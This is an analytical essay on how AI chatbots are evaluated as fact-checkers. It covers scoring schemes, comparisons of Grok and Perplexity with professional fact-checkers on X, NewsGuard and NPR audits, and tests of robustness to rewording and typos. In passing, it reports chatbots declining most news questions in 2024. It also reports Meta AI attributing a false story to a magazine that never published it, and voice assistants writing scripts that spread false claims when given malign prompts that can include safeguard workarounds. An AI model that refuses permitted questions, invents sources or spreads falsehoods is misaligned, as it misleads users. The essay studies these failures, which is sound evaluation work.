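Label definitions are of limited help if fact-checkers don't apply their own labels consistently. The survey *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) describes the reasoning behind fine-grained ratings as complex and sometimes inconsistent. Still, the labels follow some pattern that models can learn. *When Scale Meets Diversity* tested models with seven labels on X-Fact, the source of Saju and colleagues' older claims. A small language model of an older type reached a macro F1 of 58%, while the best of the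 larger, newer models reached 17%.

#### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinal scoring penalizes a verdict more the further it is from the fact-checker's. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) numbers the labels from 1 for False to 5 for True and averages the squared difference between the model's verdict and the fact-checker's. In the ten-claim example, Model A is off by two steps on one claim and by one step on two others, for an average of (4 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.6. Model B is off by one step on seven claims, for an average of 0.7. The two scores are close, although Model A matches the fact-checker on seven claims and Model B on only three.

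Chowdhury and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 150 claims from 2024 and early 2025. Its average squared error was 2.3 when it answered from memory and 1.3 with a system that searched for evidence. These figures exclude the claims it called unverifiable, which were 61 from memory and 49 with the system.

However, ordinal scoring rewards a model for choosing middle labels. A program that answered Half True to all 150 claims would have an average squared error of 2.2, slightly lower than Gemini's when it answered from memory. Liu's closeness score, which runs from 0 to 1, has the same problem. GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 and Llama 0.71, though each matched PolitiFact's exact label on only about 30% of claims. If the six labels are evenly spaced, always answering Half True would score 0.70.

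Chowdhury and colleagues also report a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each mismatch by the squared distance between the two labels. On that measure, giving every claim the same label scores 0, while Gemini scored 0.43 from memory and 0.68 with evidence. An evaluator who gives partial credit should therefore also report a chance-corrected figure.

#### A probability instead of a label

A model could instead state how likely the claim is to be true. Evaluators could then check whether the claims it rates at 80% are true 80% of the time.

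Models are not yet good at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but were underconfident on the easiest ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 24 points on scientific claims when Gemini 2.5 Pro stated its own confidence. Combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the gap to 13 points.

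A model's score can be useful for ranking claims even when its value means little by itself. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading PolitiFact claims were on a scale from 0 to 1. False claims averaged 0.91 and true ones 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have been useless for separating them. The researchers chose cut-offs of 0.86 for this model and 0.74 for the full GPT-5.4 using the same claims on which they then measured performance, which probably inflates the results. The set also contained no Half True claims.

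Half-truths are hard to express as probabilities, because a single number can't distinguish doubt about the facts from a confident judgement that one part of a claim is right and another is wrong. "There is a 60% chance that this is true" expresses the first, while "This is half true" can express the second.

#### Accurate, and misleading?

Several of the disputed labels combine two judgements. A Half True claim may contain an error, or it may be accurate but leave out context that would change a reader's mind. *FACTors* (2025), a collection of fact-checks from many organisations, separates "misleading" from "partially true", but gives each claim only one label.

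An evaluator could instead ask separately whether a claim is accurate and whether it would mislead a reader. A model could answer yes to both for the claim about researchers' estimate of swallowed plastic, which split Lenz's May panel between Mostly True and Misleading. None of these studies asked both questions about the same claims, so the case for doing so rests on examples like this one. The second question might also produce its own disagreements, because whether a claim misleads depends on what its readers already believe.

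## Grok and Perplexity compared with professional fact-checkers on X

On X, people can check a post by tagging a chatbot in a public reply. When a user writes "@grok is this true?", an automated account running xAI's Grok answers in a few sentences, without choosing from a list of labels. Perplexity ran a similar account. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, they also found that such replies changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

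Unlike the Lenz studies, this study includes a human baseline, which is the score that people reach on the same task. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the posts, so Renault and colleagues could compare how often a bot agreed with a fact-checker with how often the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the early version of the paper, both bots scored lower than the fact-checkers. In a later version, Grok scored almost as high as they did, but the two results may come from different Grok systems.

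### Turning replies into ratings

Researchers have to classify each written reply as "true", "false" or something in between before they can count agreements. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured how reliable this step is on Grok replies from January and February 2026. They had a small Claude model code each reply as true, false, mixed or declined. The instructions counted a reply as true if Grok affirmed the claim "fully or with minor caveats". If a reply confirms a statistic but adds that it dates from 2019, the coder has to decide whether the date is a minor caveat.

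Two people then coded 100 of the replies. They chose the same category for 84% of them, and each matched Claude on 74%. Nearly all the mismatches were about whether a reply was mixed. When both people chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time.

If the study by Renault and colleagues has similar coding errors, they affect some of its figures more than others. In the early version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6%. Coders seldom confuse true with false, so the 13.6% is probably about right. The 52.6% is less certain because it depends on how the coder classified replies that fell between true and false.

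How those replies are counted also has a large effect on how similar the bots appear. On the remaining 34% of posts, at least one bot's rating was neither true nor false. Excluding those posts, the bots agreed on 52.6 / (52.6 + 13.6) = 79%. That is an upper limit for posts where both gave a true or false verdict, since some of the agreements may have been between two in-between ratings. When Wack and Warren asked Perplexity's Sonar model about posts that Grok had called true or false, Sonar agreed with Grok on about 82% of those it could resolve. A report that Grok and Perplexity agree half the time and one that they agree four times in five could therefore describe much the same behaviour.

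Researchers also have to decide which messages are requests for a fact-check. Renault and colleagues counted 7.6% of all interactions with the bots as requests. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classed 17.8% of messages to Grok as attempts to verify something, although their sample covered many languages and a shorter period. Some requests are jokes at the poster's expense. Wack and Warren classed 24% of queries as rhetorical or as containing no question, and they report that Renault and colleagues excluded about 5% of answers as humorous.

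Another problem is that a post can make several claims. If one user asks Grok about a number in the post and another asks Perplexity about a quotation, the bots could give opposite verdicts and both be right.

### Two versions of the comparison with fact-checkers

The early version compared ratings on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched those of the human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. Renault and colleagues report that the bots' rates were significantly lower.

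Coding errors could account for part of this gap. The fact-checkers rated the posts themselves, whereas the bots' ratings had to be inferred from prose. Suppose that a bot was exactly as good as a fact-checker, with 64% of its intended verdicts matching, and that the coder put 8% of its replies in the wrong one of three categories. (Two coders who each made that many errors independently would differ on about 15% of replies, close to what Wack and Warren found.) If half of the miscoded replies that had not matched now happened to match, the bot's measured rate would be:

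0.92 × 64% + 0.08 × 36% × 0.5 = 60%

So the bot would appear to be 4 points worse than the fact-checkers even if it were no worse. Grok's actual gap was 9.5 points.

In September 2026, Renault and colleagues released a fifth version of their paper with two more authors, Hause Lin and Gordon Pennycook, and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts; Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

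The 54.5% in the early version is for the bot on X. Wack and Warren don't specify whether "Grok-3" means the bot or the underlying model tested directly. Their use of a model's name suggests a direct test, but they mention the figure while discussing the accuracy of the bots' answers.

If the figure is for the bot, its gap to the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, and the early conclusion that it does worse than professionals no longer holds. Only 3.4 points of that change came from a rise in the bot's own rate, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The other 4.7 points came from the fact-checkers, who agreed with each other less often than in the early version.

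If the figure is for the model tested directly, it largely repeats the early version's finding that Grok, tested this way, did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers. In that case, the finding that the bot fell short would still hold.

A gap of 1.4 points on 188 posts doesn't show that Grok is as good as a fact-checker. A percentage based on 188 posts has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the study could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

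Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with Community Notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Not all of these ratings are mistakes. Wack and Warren found that 37% of displayed notes on posts Grok had judged true criticised the framing, missing context or a side detail without disputing the main claim.

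### The bot on X and the model behind it

Developers can send text to a model directly through its programming interface, or API, instead of using the public app or bot. In the early version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often through the API than as a bot on X. The published figures don't separate the several possible reasons for this difference.

Replies on X and later API tests differ in timing. In Wack and Warren's sample, the bot's median response time was 59 seconds, and people often ask about a post while the news is still developing. When a researcher sends the same post to the API weeks later, the model may benefit from reporting published since then. If it can search, it may find a published fact-check of the post.

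The bot and the API version also receive different input. The bot answers inside a conversation, and Bobek and colleagues describe it as drawing on live discussion on X and having a deliberately humorous persona. Through the API, a researcher can send the post by itself, ask for a careful assessment and request one of a fixed set of labels. Using fixed labels removes the coding errors described above, so the API version could score higher without assessing claims any more accurately.

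Search may also affect how closely Grok agrees with professionals. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya quotes the philosopher Dan Williams as saying that Grok's evaluations roughly correspond to those of professionals "when it is augmented with search capabilities". This second-hand summary doesn't show how much the bot itself used search.

An evaluator could test these explanations by sending each post to the API when the bot replies, once alone and once with the whole conversation. If the API version still did better with the same conversation at the same time, the model's settings would be the likely cause. If it no longer did better, the likely cause would be timing or context.

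Studies that use only the API, such as the Lenz panels and the PolitiFact tests by DeVerna and colleagues, therefore measure what a model can do under the researcher's conditions, and the public may see different answers. The public version may sometimes perform better. Full Fact tested models through APIs because it could not tell which version people were using in the apps, but Gemini's own website reportedly debunked claims that had caused problems in those tests.

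An API test can miss errors that a bot makes during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the war in June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verifications. If the researchers had sent the same questions to the API a month later, the model could have found settled answers to many of them. But nobody can now rerun the bot as it was that June, so other researchers can only check the saved replies.

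### How often professional fact-checkers agree

The agreement rates of 59% and 64% between professionals are similar to what an earlier study found. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They rated each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". All three chose the same rating for 49.3% of the articles, exactly two did for 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%.

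When two of three people agree, one of the three possible pairs matches. The average pair of fact-checkers therefore agreed on this share of articles:

49.3% + 42.0% × 1/3 = 63%

Their agreement was 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. They agreed less about political articles than about others.

These figures also put a limit on how well any model could do. Imagine one that always gave the rating chosen by most of the fact-checkers. It would match all three on 49.3% of the articles, two of the three on 42.0%, and one of the three on the remaining 8.7%. Its average agreement with an individual fact-checker would be:

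49.3% + 42.0% × 2/3 + 8.7% × 1/3 = 80%

Even a model with perfect judgement could score no higher than 80% against individual fact-checkers on these articles. A model could beat the 63% by giving the majority rating more often than a typical fact-checker does. If researchers scored a model with perfect judgement only against the majority rating, on the 91% of articles that have one, it would get 100%. An evaluator who reports agreement with human fact-checkers should therefore state whether that means one fact-checker or the majority, and calculate the human baseline the same way.

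#### When two organisations check the same claim

Other researchers have compared verdicts that fact-checking organisations had already published. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. Of 11,639 Snopes articles, 749 had a match at PolitiFact, and the ratings were identical for 69.6% of them. Lee and colleagues then read the 228 mismatches and sorted them by cause:

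| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes published earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

They conclude that the two organisations agree closely, with only one conflict in 749 claims. It is fair not to count the 57 pairs that turned out to be different claims as conflicts. Without those pairs, the ratings were identical for 521 of 692 claims, or 75%. But the differences in focus that they also excuse would count as errors if a model were being tested. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because office budgets had risen. A model that answered "False" would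 be marked wrong against PolitiFact's full scale. A model's raw score is comparable with the one-in-749 figure only if someone has also reviewed the model's mismatches and excused them on the same grounds.

Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, the two had only 77 checked statements in common. They gave the same rating to 49 of them (64%) and a close one to another 22, which brings agreement to 92% if close ratings count. An early abstract, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and concluded that there was "little agreement". The published abstract is milder and reports that the two did fairly well on statements that were outright true or false.

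#### The effect of using only claims that both checked

Fact-checkers choose what to check, so the claims that two of them have both covered are likely to be prominent, checkable and false. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection of professional fact-checks were "true", whereas Grok judged 51% of the posts that X users asked about to be true, among those it called true or false. When most of the claims are false, frequent agreement is weak evidence of reliability. Fact-checking organisations may also drop claims they can't settle, which removes some of the hardest cases.

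*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) is an extreme case of how selection can hide disagreement between fact-checkers. The researchers searched a *Washington Post* database for 513 statements by President Trump that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. They found 77% of them, and the two organisations agreed almost completely on whether those statements were deceptive. But the database contained only statements that the *Post* considered false or misleading. If the *Post* had checked one of PolitiFact's statements and found it accurate, the statement would have been missing from the database and counted as a difference in selection, not as a contradiction.

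Fact-checkers' published verdicts aren't always independent of one another. In April 2021, Snopes rated a claim about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False" in an article that cited the Snopes check. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of claims about that year's war in Iran, found that Grok's bot on X also sometimes cites professional fact-checkers, and its agreement with them in those cases is partly copying.

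Renault and colleagues avoided most of these selection problems by hiring fact-checkers to rate posts that users had asked the bots about. This may be one reason their fact-checkers agreed with each other less often than Snopes and PolitiFact did.

### AVeriTeC and the limits of a human baseline

The August version of the Lenz study uses the AVeriTeC annotators' kappa of 0.619 as its human baseline because it has none of its own. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) obtained that figure in *AVeriTeC* by having a second group of annotators relabel 100 of the claims as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", or "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking".

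The 0.619 is a free-marginal kappa, which assumes that chance would spread the verdicts evenly over the labels. With four labels, chance agreement is 25%, so the figure means that the annotators agreed on about 71% of the claims:

(0.714 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.619

Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this version because most of the claims were refuted. They also report Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators used each label. This puts chance agreement at about 42% and lowers kappa to 0.503.

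The second figure is better to compare with the Lenz panel's alpha of about 0.47, because both estimate chance agreement from the labels used. The gap between people and models is then 0.03 instead of 0.15. This small gap doesn't show that the models agree with each other about as well as people would, because the annotators had an easier task. They weren't trained journalists, but they worked from a professional's published article on the claim and were asked to break its reasoning down into questions and answers. The Lenz models had to find the evidence themselves. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had also discarded any claim on which two annotators' verdicts still differed after a second attempt, so the 100 claims came from a set without some of the most disputed ones.

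The human figures in these studies look alike, but they come from very different tasks:

| Study | Claims | Labels | Same verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renault and colleagues, early version | Posts that X users asked about | Shared | 64% |
| Renault and colleagues, later version | Posts that X users asked about | Shared | 59% |
| Allen and colleagues | Articles flagged by Facebook's software | Shared | 63% |
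| Lim | Statements that both organisations chose | Different scales | 64% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claims that both organisations chose | Different scales | 70% |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Claims with a published fact-check | Shared | 71% |

Human scores are a fair baseline for a model only if the people judged the same claims, with the same labels and the same evidence. If the claims differ, one group may have had easier ones. If the number of labels differs, so does the agreement expected by chance. Evidence is the hardest to equalise. A fact-checker who rates a post a month later may know facts that emerged after the bot replied, while the bot had about a minute and only what was online at the time. An evaluator could save the pages available when the bot replied and give the fact-checkers only those. This would show how well the bot weighs evidence, but checking whether it gave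 users the right answer would require fact-checkers to use everything learned since.

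## How the question is worded: false narratives put to chatbots

People often word their questions to chatbots in ways that take a side. Someone who has read that Ukraine bombed one of its own monasteries may ask whether it happened, or may assume it did and ask why. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of both wordings, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. A year earlier, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, but the difference between the two results could be due entirely to how the tests were designed.

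### Fifteen narratives, two questions each

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-check of each. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question about whether the event happened and a leading question that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all the chatbots challenged the premise.

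In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with search access. NPR collected results from four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex), including the AI summaries that the first three show above their links.

NPR checked whether each AI answer opened with a correct yes or no or challenged the premise, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three tests was a debunk, one that met none was a complete fail, and the rest were "muddled", which NPR also counted as failures. For example, Meta AI presented as fact a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Meta AI added only in the sixth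 paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the narrative at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a single background article among nine misleading links was enough for a pass. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines, and the leniency toward search engines makes that result more convincing.

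The AI summaries debunked the narratives more than half the time overall, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left narratives unchallenged more often than the search links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's debunked a minority, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. But Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half, so Bing's result depends on 14 answers at most. The engines also summarised different sets of questions, and some sets may have been harder.

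Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. This is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often ordinary users encounter falsehoods, but not to using them to compare products on the same hard questions. Google also said that some of the answers had already been updated, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Rerunning those questions now would therefore reveal little about how the products handle new falsehoods.

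### Hostile prompts and pooled rates

In NewsGuard's audits, analysts choose ten false claims and put each to every chatbot in three ways, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*. The "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, and the "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for more details. The "malign" prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards.

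In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested voice assistants on 20 false claims, using the same three kinds of prompt. The malign prompts asked for a script that narrated the claim as if it were true. The rates by prompt type come from a NewsGuard chart described in The Decoder's technology news report *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The last column is calculated from those rates.

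| | Neutral | Leading | Malign | All three | Without malign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Voice | 5% | 10% | 50% | 22% | 7.5% |
| Gemini Live | 5% | 20% | 45% | 23% | 12.5% |
| Alexa+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A pooled rate is an average of the rates for each prompt type, weighted by how many prompts of that type the evaluator used. Here each type made up a third of the prompts. Leaving out the malign prompts lowers ChatGPT's rate by two-thirds without any change in its answers. The mix also affects the ranking, because ChatGPT did worse than Gemini on malign prompts and better on leading ones.

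Malign prompts also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is different from fact-checking. ChatGPT repeated one of the 20 claims when asked neutrally but wrote scripts for ten when given malign prompts. So it wrote scripts for at least nine false claims that it did not repeat when asked neutrally, and its failure to refuse those requests doesn't show that it misjudged the claims.

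NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because propagandists use chatbots this way and other users have already made up their minds. That is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but a reader who wants to know how chatbots answer an honest question needs the rate for neutral prompts on its own.

### Counting the answers that chatbots refuse to give

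NewsGuard classifies each response as a debunk, a non-response (such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question"), or misinformation, which includes repeating the claim with only a note of caution. Its monthly "fail rate" counts both non-responses and misinformation.

In September 2025, NewsGuard led instead with the misinformation rate alone. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The debunk rates below are 100% minus the other two rates.

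| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate | 49% | 35% |

In 2024, most chatbots were trained to decline most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Once they stopped declining to answer, they repeated nearly twice as many falsehoods and also debunked more of them.

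The chatbots may be repeating more falsehoods because they answer more often, not because they have become worse at judging claims. The rate of repeated falsehoods rose by 17 percentage points, and a year earlier the chatbots had declined 31% of the prompts. If they would have got 55% (17/31) of those declined prompts wrong, answering more often would explain the whole rise. Nobody knows what they would have answered, and the false claims were different in the two years.

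NewsGuard has not always counted refusals as failures. In a 2024 audit of Russian narratives, as summarised in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 181 of 570 chatbot responses repeated the falsehood (29 of them with a disclaimer), 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals to answer. NewsGuard grouped the refusals with the debunks as containing no misinformation. Counting only repeated falsehoods gives a failure rate of 32%, while the later definition, which also counts refusals, would give 57%.

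### Why the 2025 and 2026 figures differ

The chatbots failed to debunk false narratives about 25% of the time in NPR's test and 35% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. The tests differed in several ways, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that chatbots improved.

One difference between the tests is which chatbots they covered. NewsGuard's ten included Inflection's, which repeated false claims 57% of the time, and Perplexity, at 47%, but the later test included neither. The Decoder lists August 2025 rates for five of the six chatbots in the later test: 40% each for ChatGPT and Meta AI, 37% for Copilot, 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. Their average is 29%, which removes about 6 points of the 10-point gap between the tests.

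NPR also used no malign prompts. Suppose that these five chatbots failed on half of the malign prompts in 2025, as the voice assistants roughly did in 2026. To average 29% over all three types, they would have failed on only about 18% of the neutral and leading ones:

(3 × 28.7 − 50) / 2 = 18%

On that assumption, the 2025 chatbots did better than the 2026 ones on comparable prompts. The true malign rate may have been lower, and NPR probably scored more strictly, since it counted answers that started badly but reached the right conclusion as muddled. These adjustments are too rough to show that chatbots got worse, but large enough that the two headline figures are not evidence of improvement.

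The age of the claims matters too. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading and warns that chatbots give different answers once reliable reporting appears. Some of the narratives in the NPR test were seven months old. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a test NewsGuard ran six days after a rumour appeared that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Analysts asked 11 chatbots a neutral question about the rumour, and six repeated it as fact. At least two mainstream news outlets had carried the story. A chatbot asked months later could have found the denials from the airline and the flight-tracking site.

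NewsGuard's own fail rate also varies widely from month to month. It was 24% in May 2025, 40% in June, 25% in July and 35% in August. The chatbots can hardly have changed that much and back again in four months, so the choice of claims probably explains most of the variation. June's figure comes from 330 responses about only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot fails on every prompt adds 10 points. The May audit focused on a Russian propaganda network, the closest match to the narratives in the NPR test. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a result almost the same as NPR's. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

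Like Lenz, NewsGuard has a commercial interest in its own figures. It states in a press release that it sells data AI companies use to build safeguards (NewsGuard, 2025). It also chooses the claims and writes the fact-checks used to grade the chatbots' answers.

### Why a test needs true claims

Every narrative in the NPR test was false, as is every claim in NewsGuard's audits. A program that replied "No, that is disinformation" to everything would therefore get a perfect score. Suppose the evaluator added 15 true reports to the 15 false narratives and compared that program with an imperfect but useful model:

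| | False narratives rejected | True reports accepted | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that rejects everything | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 50% |
| Useful model | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 87% |

The program ranks first on the false narratives alone, scoring 100% against 80%. No commercial chatbot is this extreme, but models can lean the same way. GPT-5.4, for example, recognised 91% of the claims on the false side of PolitiFact's scale but only 66% of those on the true side. A test of false claims alone would not have shown this gap.

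Alexa+ repeated none of the 20 false claims. Blachez and colleagues connect this with its access to reliable news, since Amazon has agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. They write that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false. But an assistant that avoids anything controversial would also have a fail rate of 0%, because this audit did not count refusals as failures. To separate the two explanations, the evaluators would have to ask Alexa+ about true stories that sound just as alarming.

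The true claims have to resemble the false ones, or a model could tell them apart by tone. Good true claims often come from the same events as the false ones. Russia did shell the monastery, so "Why did Russia shell the monastery?" would be a fair control for the leading question about Ukraine. A chatbot that challenges the premise of both questions is reacting to the type of question, not checking the facts. Malign prompts need controls as well. If an assistant refuses to write a radio script about a false event, the evaluator should also ask for one about a real event.

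### The same question in other words

Neutral and leading questions differ in what they assume, so it's reasonable for a model to answer them differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers also change when the meaning stays the same. It takes questions from four public test sets, two on facts and two on mathematics, and uses GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each.

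They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a second model checked that the two implied each other. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98%, depending on the test set, asked exactly the same thing.

Thirteen models answered every version, with settings meant to remove randomness. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives some of their results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A mismatch is a question where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings.

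| Model and test set | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common grade | Mismatch | At least two different grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, but its grade changed on one question in seven. These changes largely cancelled out, as they did when Liu reworded the instructions for PolitiFact claims. An evaluator who wants only overall accuracy can therefore use a single wording. But the changes may not cancel out in a count of the claims on which models disagree, because any changed verdict can create or remove a disagreement.

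Some mismatches occur because a model gives a wrong answer to one wording and doesn't attempt an answer to the other. Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, got about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right with either wording, so at least 20 of its 22 points of mismatch must be of this kind.

The last column also needs some caution because, like a panel disagreement rate, it can only rise as the evaluator adds more wordings, and a single paraphrase that changes the meaning is enough to produce a second grade. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, but even these changed some of their answers. The models tested are now old, so current ones may well do better.

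As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues suggest having the model paraphrase the question several times before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this gave six of seven models more correct answers. But GPT-3.5 declined far less often, so its correct answers rose from 9% to 12% while its wrong ones rose from 40% to 68%, a worse result for someone checking a rumour. GPT-4.1 did better. Its correct answers rose by 2 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

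### Typos, odd spellings and jumbled words

Real questions also contain mistakes. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 16 kinds of small change to claims from FEVER, a large collection of short statements that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. They used 9,999 claims, split equally among supported, refuted and "not enough information", so a model that rejected everything would score 33%. They gave the models evidence with each claim and altered only the claim.

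They tested three small open models. These are the accuracies of two of them when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Change to the claim | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| "Did not" becomes "didn't" | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Half the words respelled by sound | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| Word order jumbled | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Half the letters replaced by lookalikes, as in "M3xican" | 46.6% | 50.9% |

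Ordinary typing errors lowered these models' scores by 5 or 6 points, and heavily disguised text lowered them by more than 25. The third model, Llama 3 8B, was more fragile. When its prompt included worked examples, adding "and true is true" three times to the end of each claim lowered its accuracy from 67% to 41%.

Some of these losses come from flaws in the test. In one published example, the letter-swapping program changed the release year of *No Way Out* in a true claim from 1997 to 1979. Llama and Gemma correctly answered that the evidence refuted the altered claim, but Mamta and Cocarascu counted both answers as errors.

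Other drops in accuracy look like a side effect of the procedure. Shortening "did not", writing out "didn't" and spelling out numbers each lowered Llama's accuracy from 57% to between 47.2% and 47.6%. Three unrelated edits are unlikely to have such similar effects, especially since many FEVER claims contain neither a number nor a contraction. A common cause, such as altered spacing or a different selection of claims, seems more likely.

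The published figures may also understate the damage. Mamta and Cocarascu report an "attack success rate", which they describe as the percentage of altered claims that fool the model. In most cases, this figure equals the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. For Gemma and contractions, that is (77.44 − 75.74) / 77.44 = 2.2%. But the fall in accuracy is a net figure, since verdicts that the edit corrects offset verdicts that it makes wrong. Far more than 2.2% of the verdicts could have changed, as they did with GPT-4.1 on paraphrased questions.

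### Claims and their opposites

Paraphrasing a claim or adding typos should not change a model's verdict, but negating the claim should reverse it. According to Mamta and Cocarascu, Zeng and Gao turned each prompt into three variants, for confirmation, negation and uncertainty, and trained a model on them to make its verdicts more consistent.

An evaluator could use the same idea to test a model. "Ukraine shelled the monastery" and "Ukraine did not shell the monastery" can't both be false, so an evaluator can tell that a model that rejects both has made at least one mistake, even without knowing which claim is true. Negating a false narrative also produces a true claim, so evaluators can easily add some of the controls that NewsGuard's audits lack.

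Denials of false claims aren't a complete substitute for true reports. They appear almost word for word in published fact-checks, so they may be unusually easy for a model with search access. Negation is also ambiguous when a claim has several parts. A denial that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally could mean that none did or that fewer did, so two models could give opposite verdicts from the same account of what happened.

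## Asking the same question again: Full Fact's daily tests

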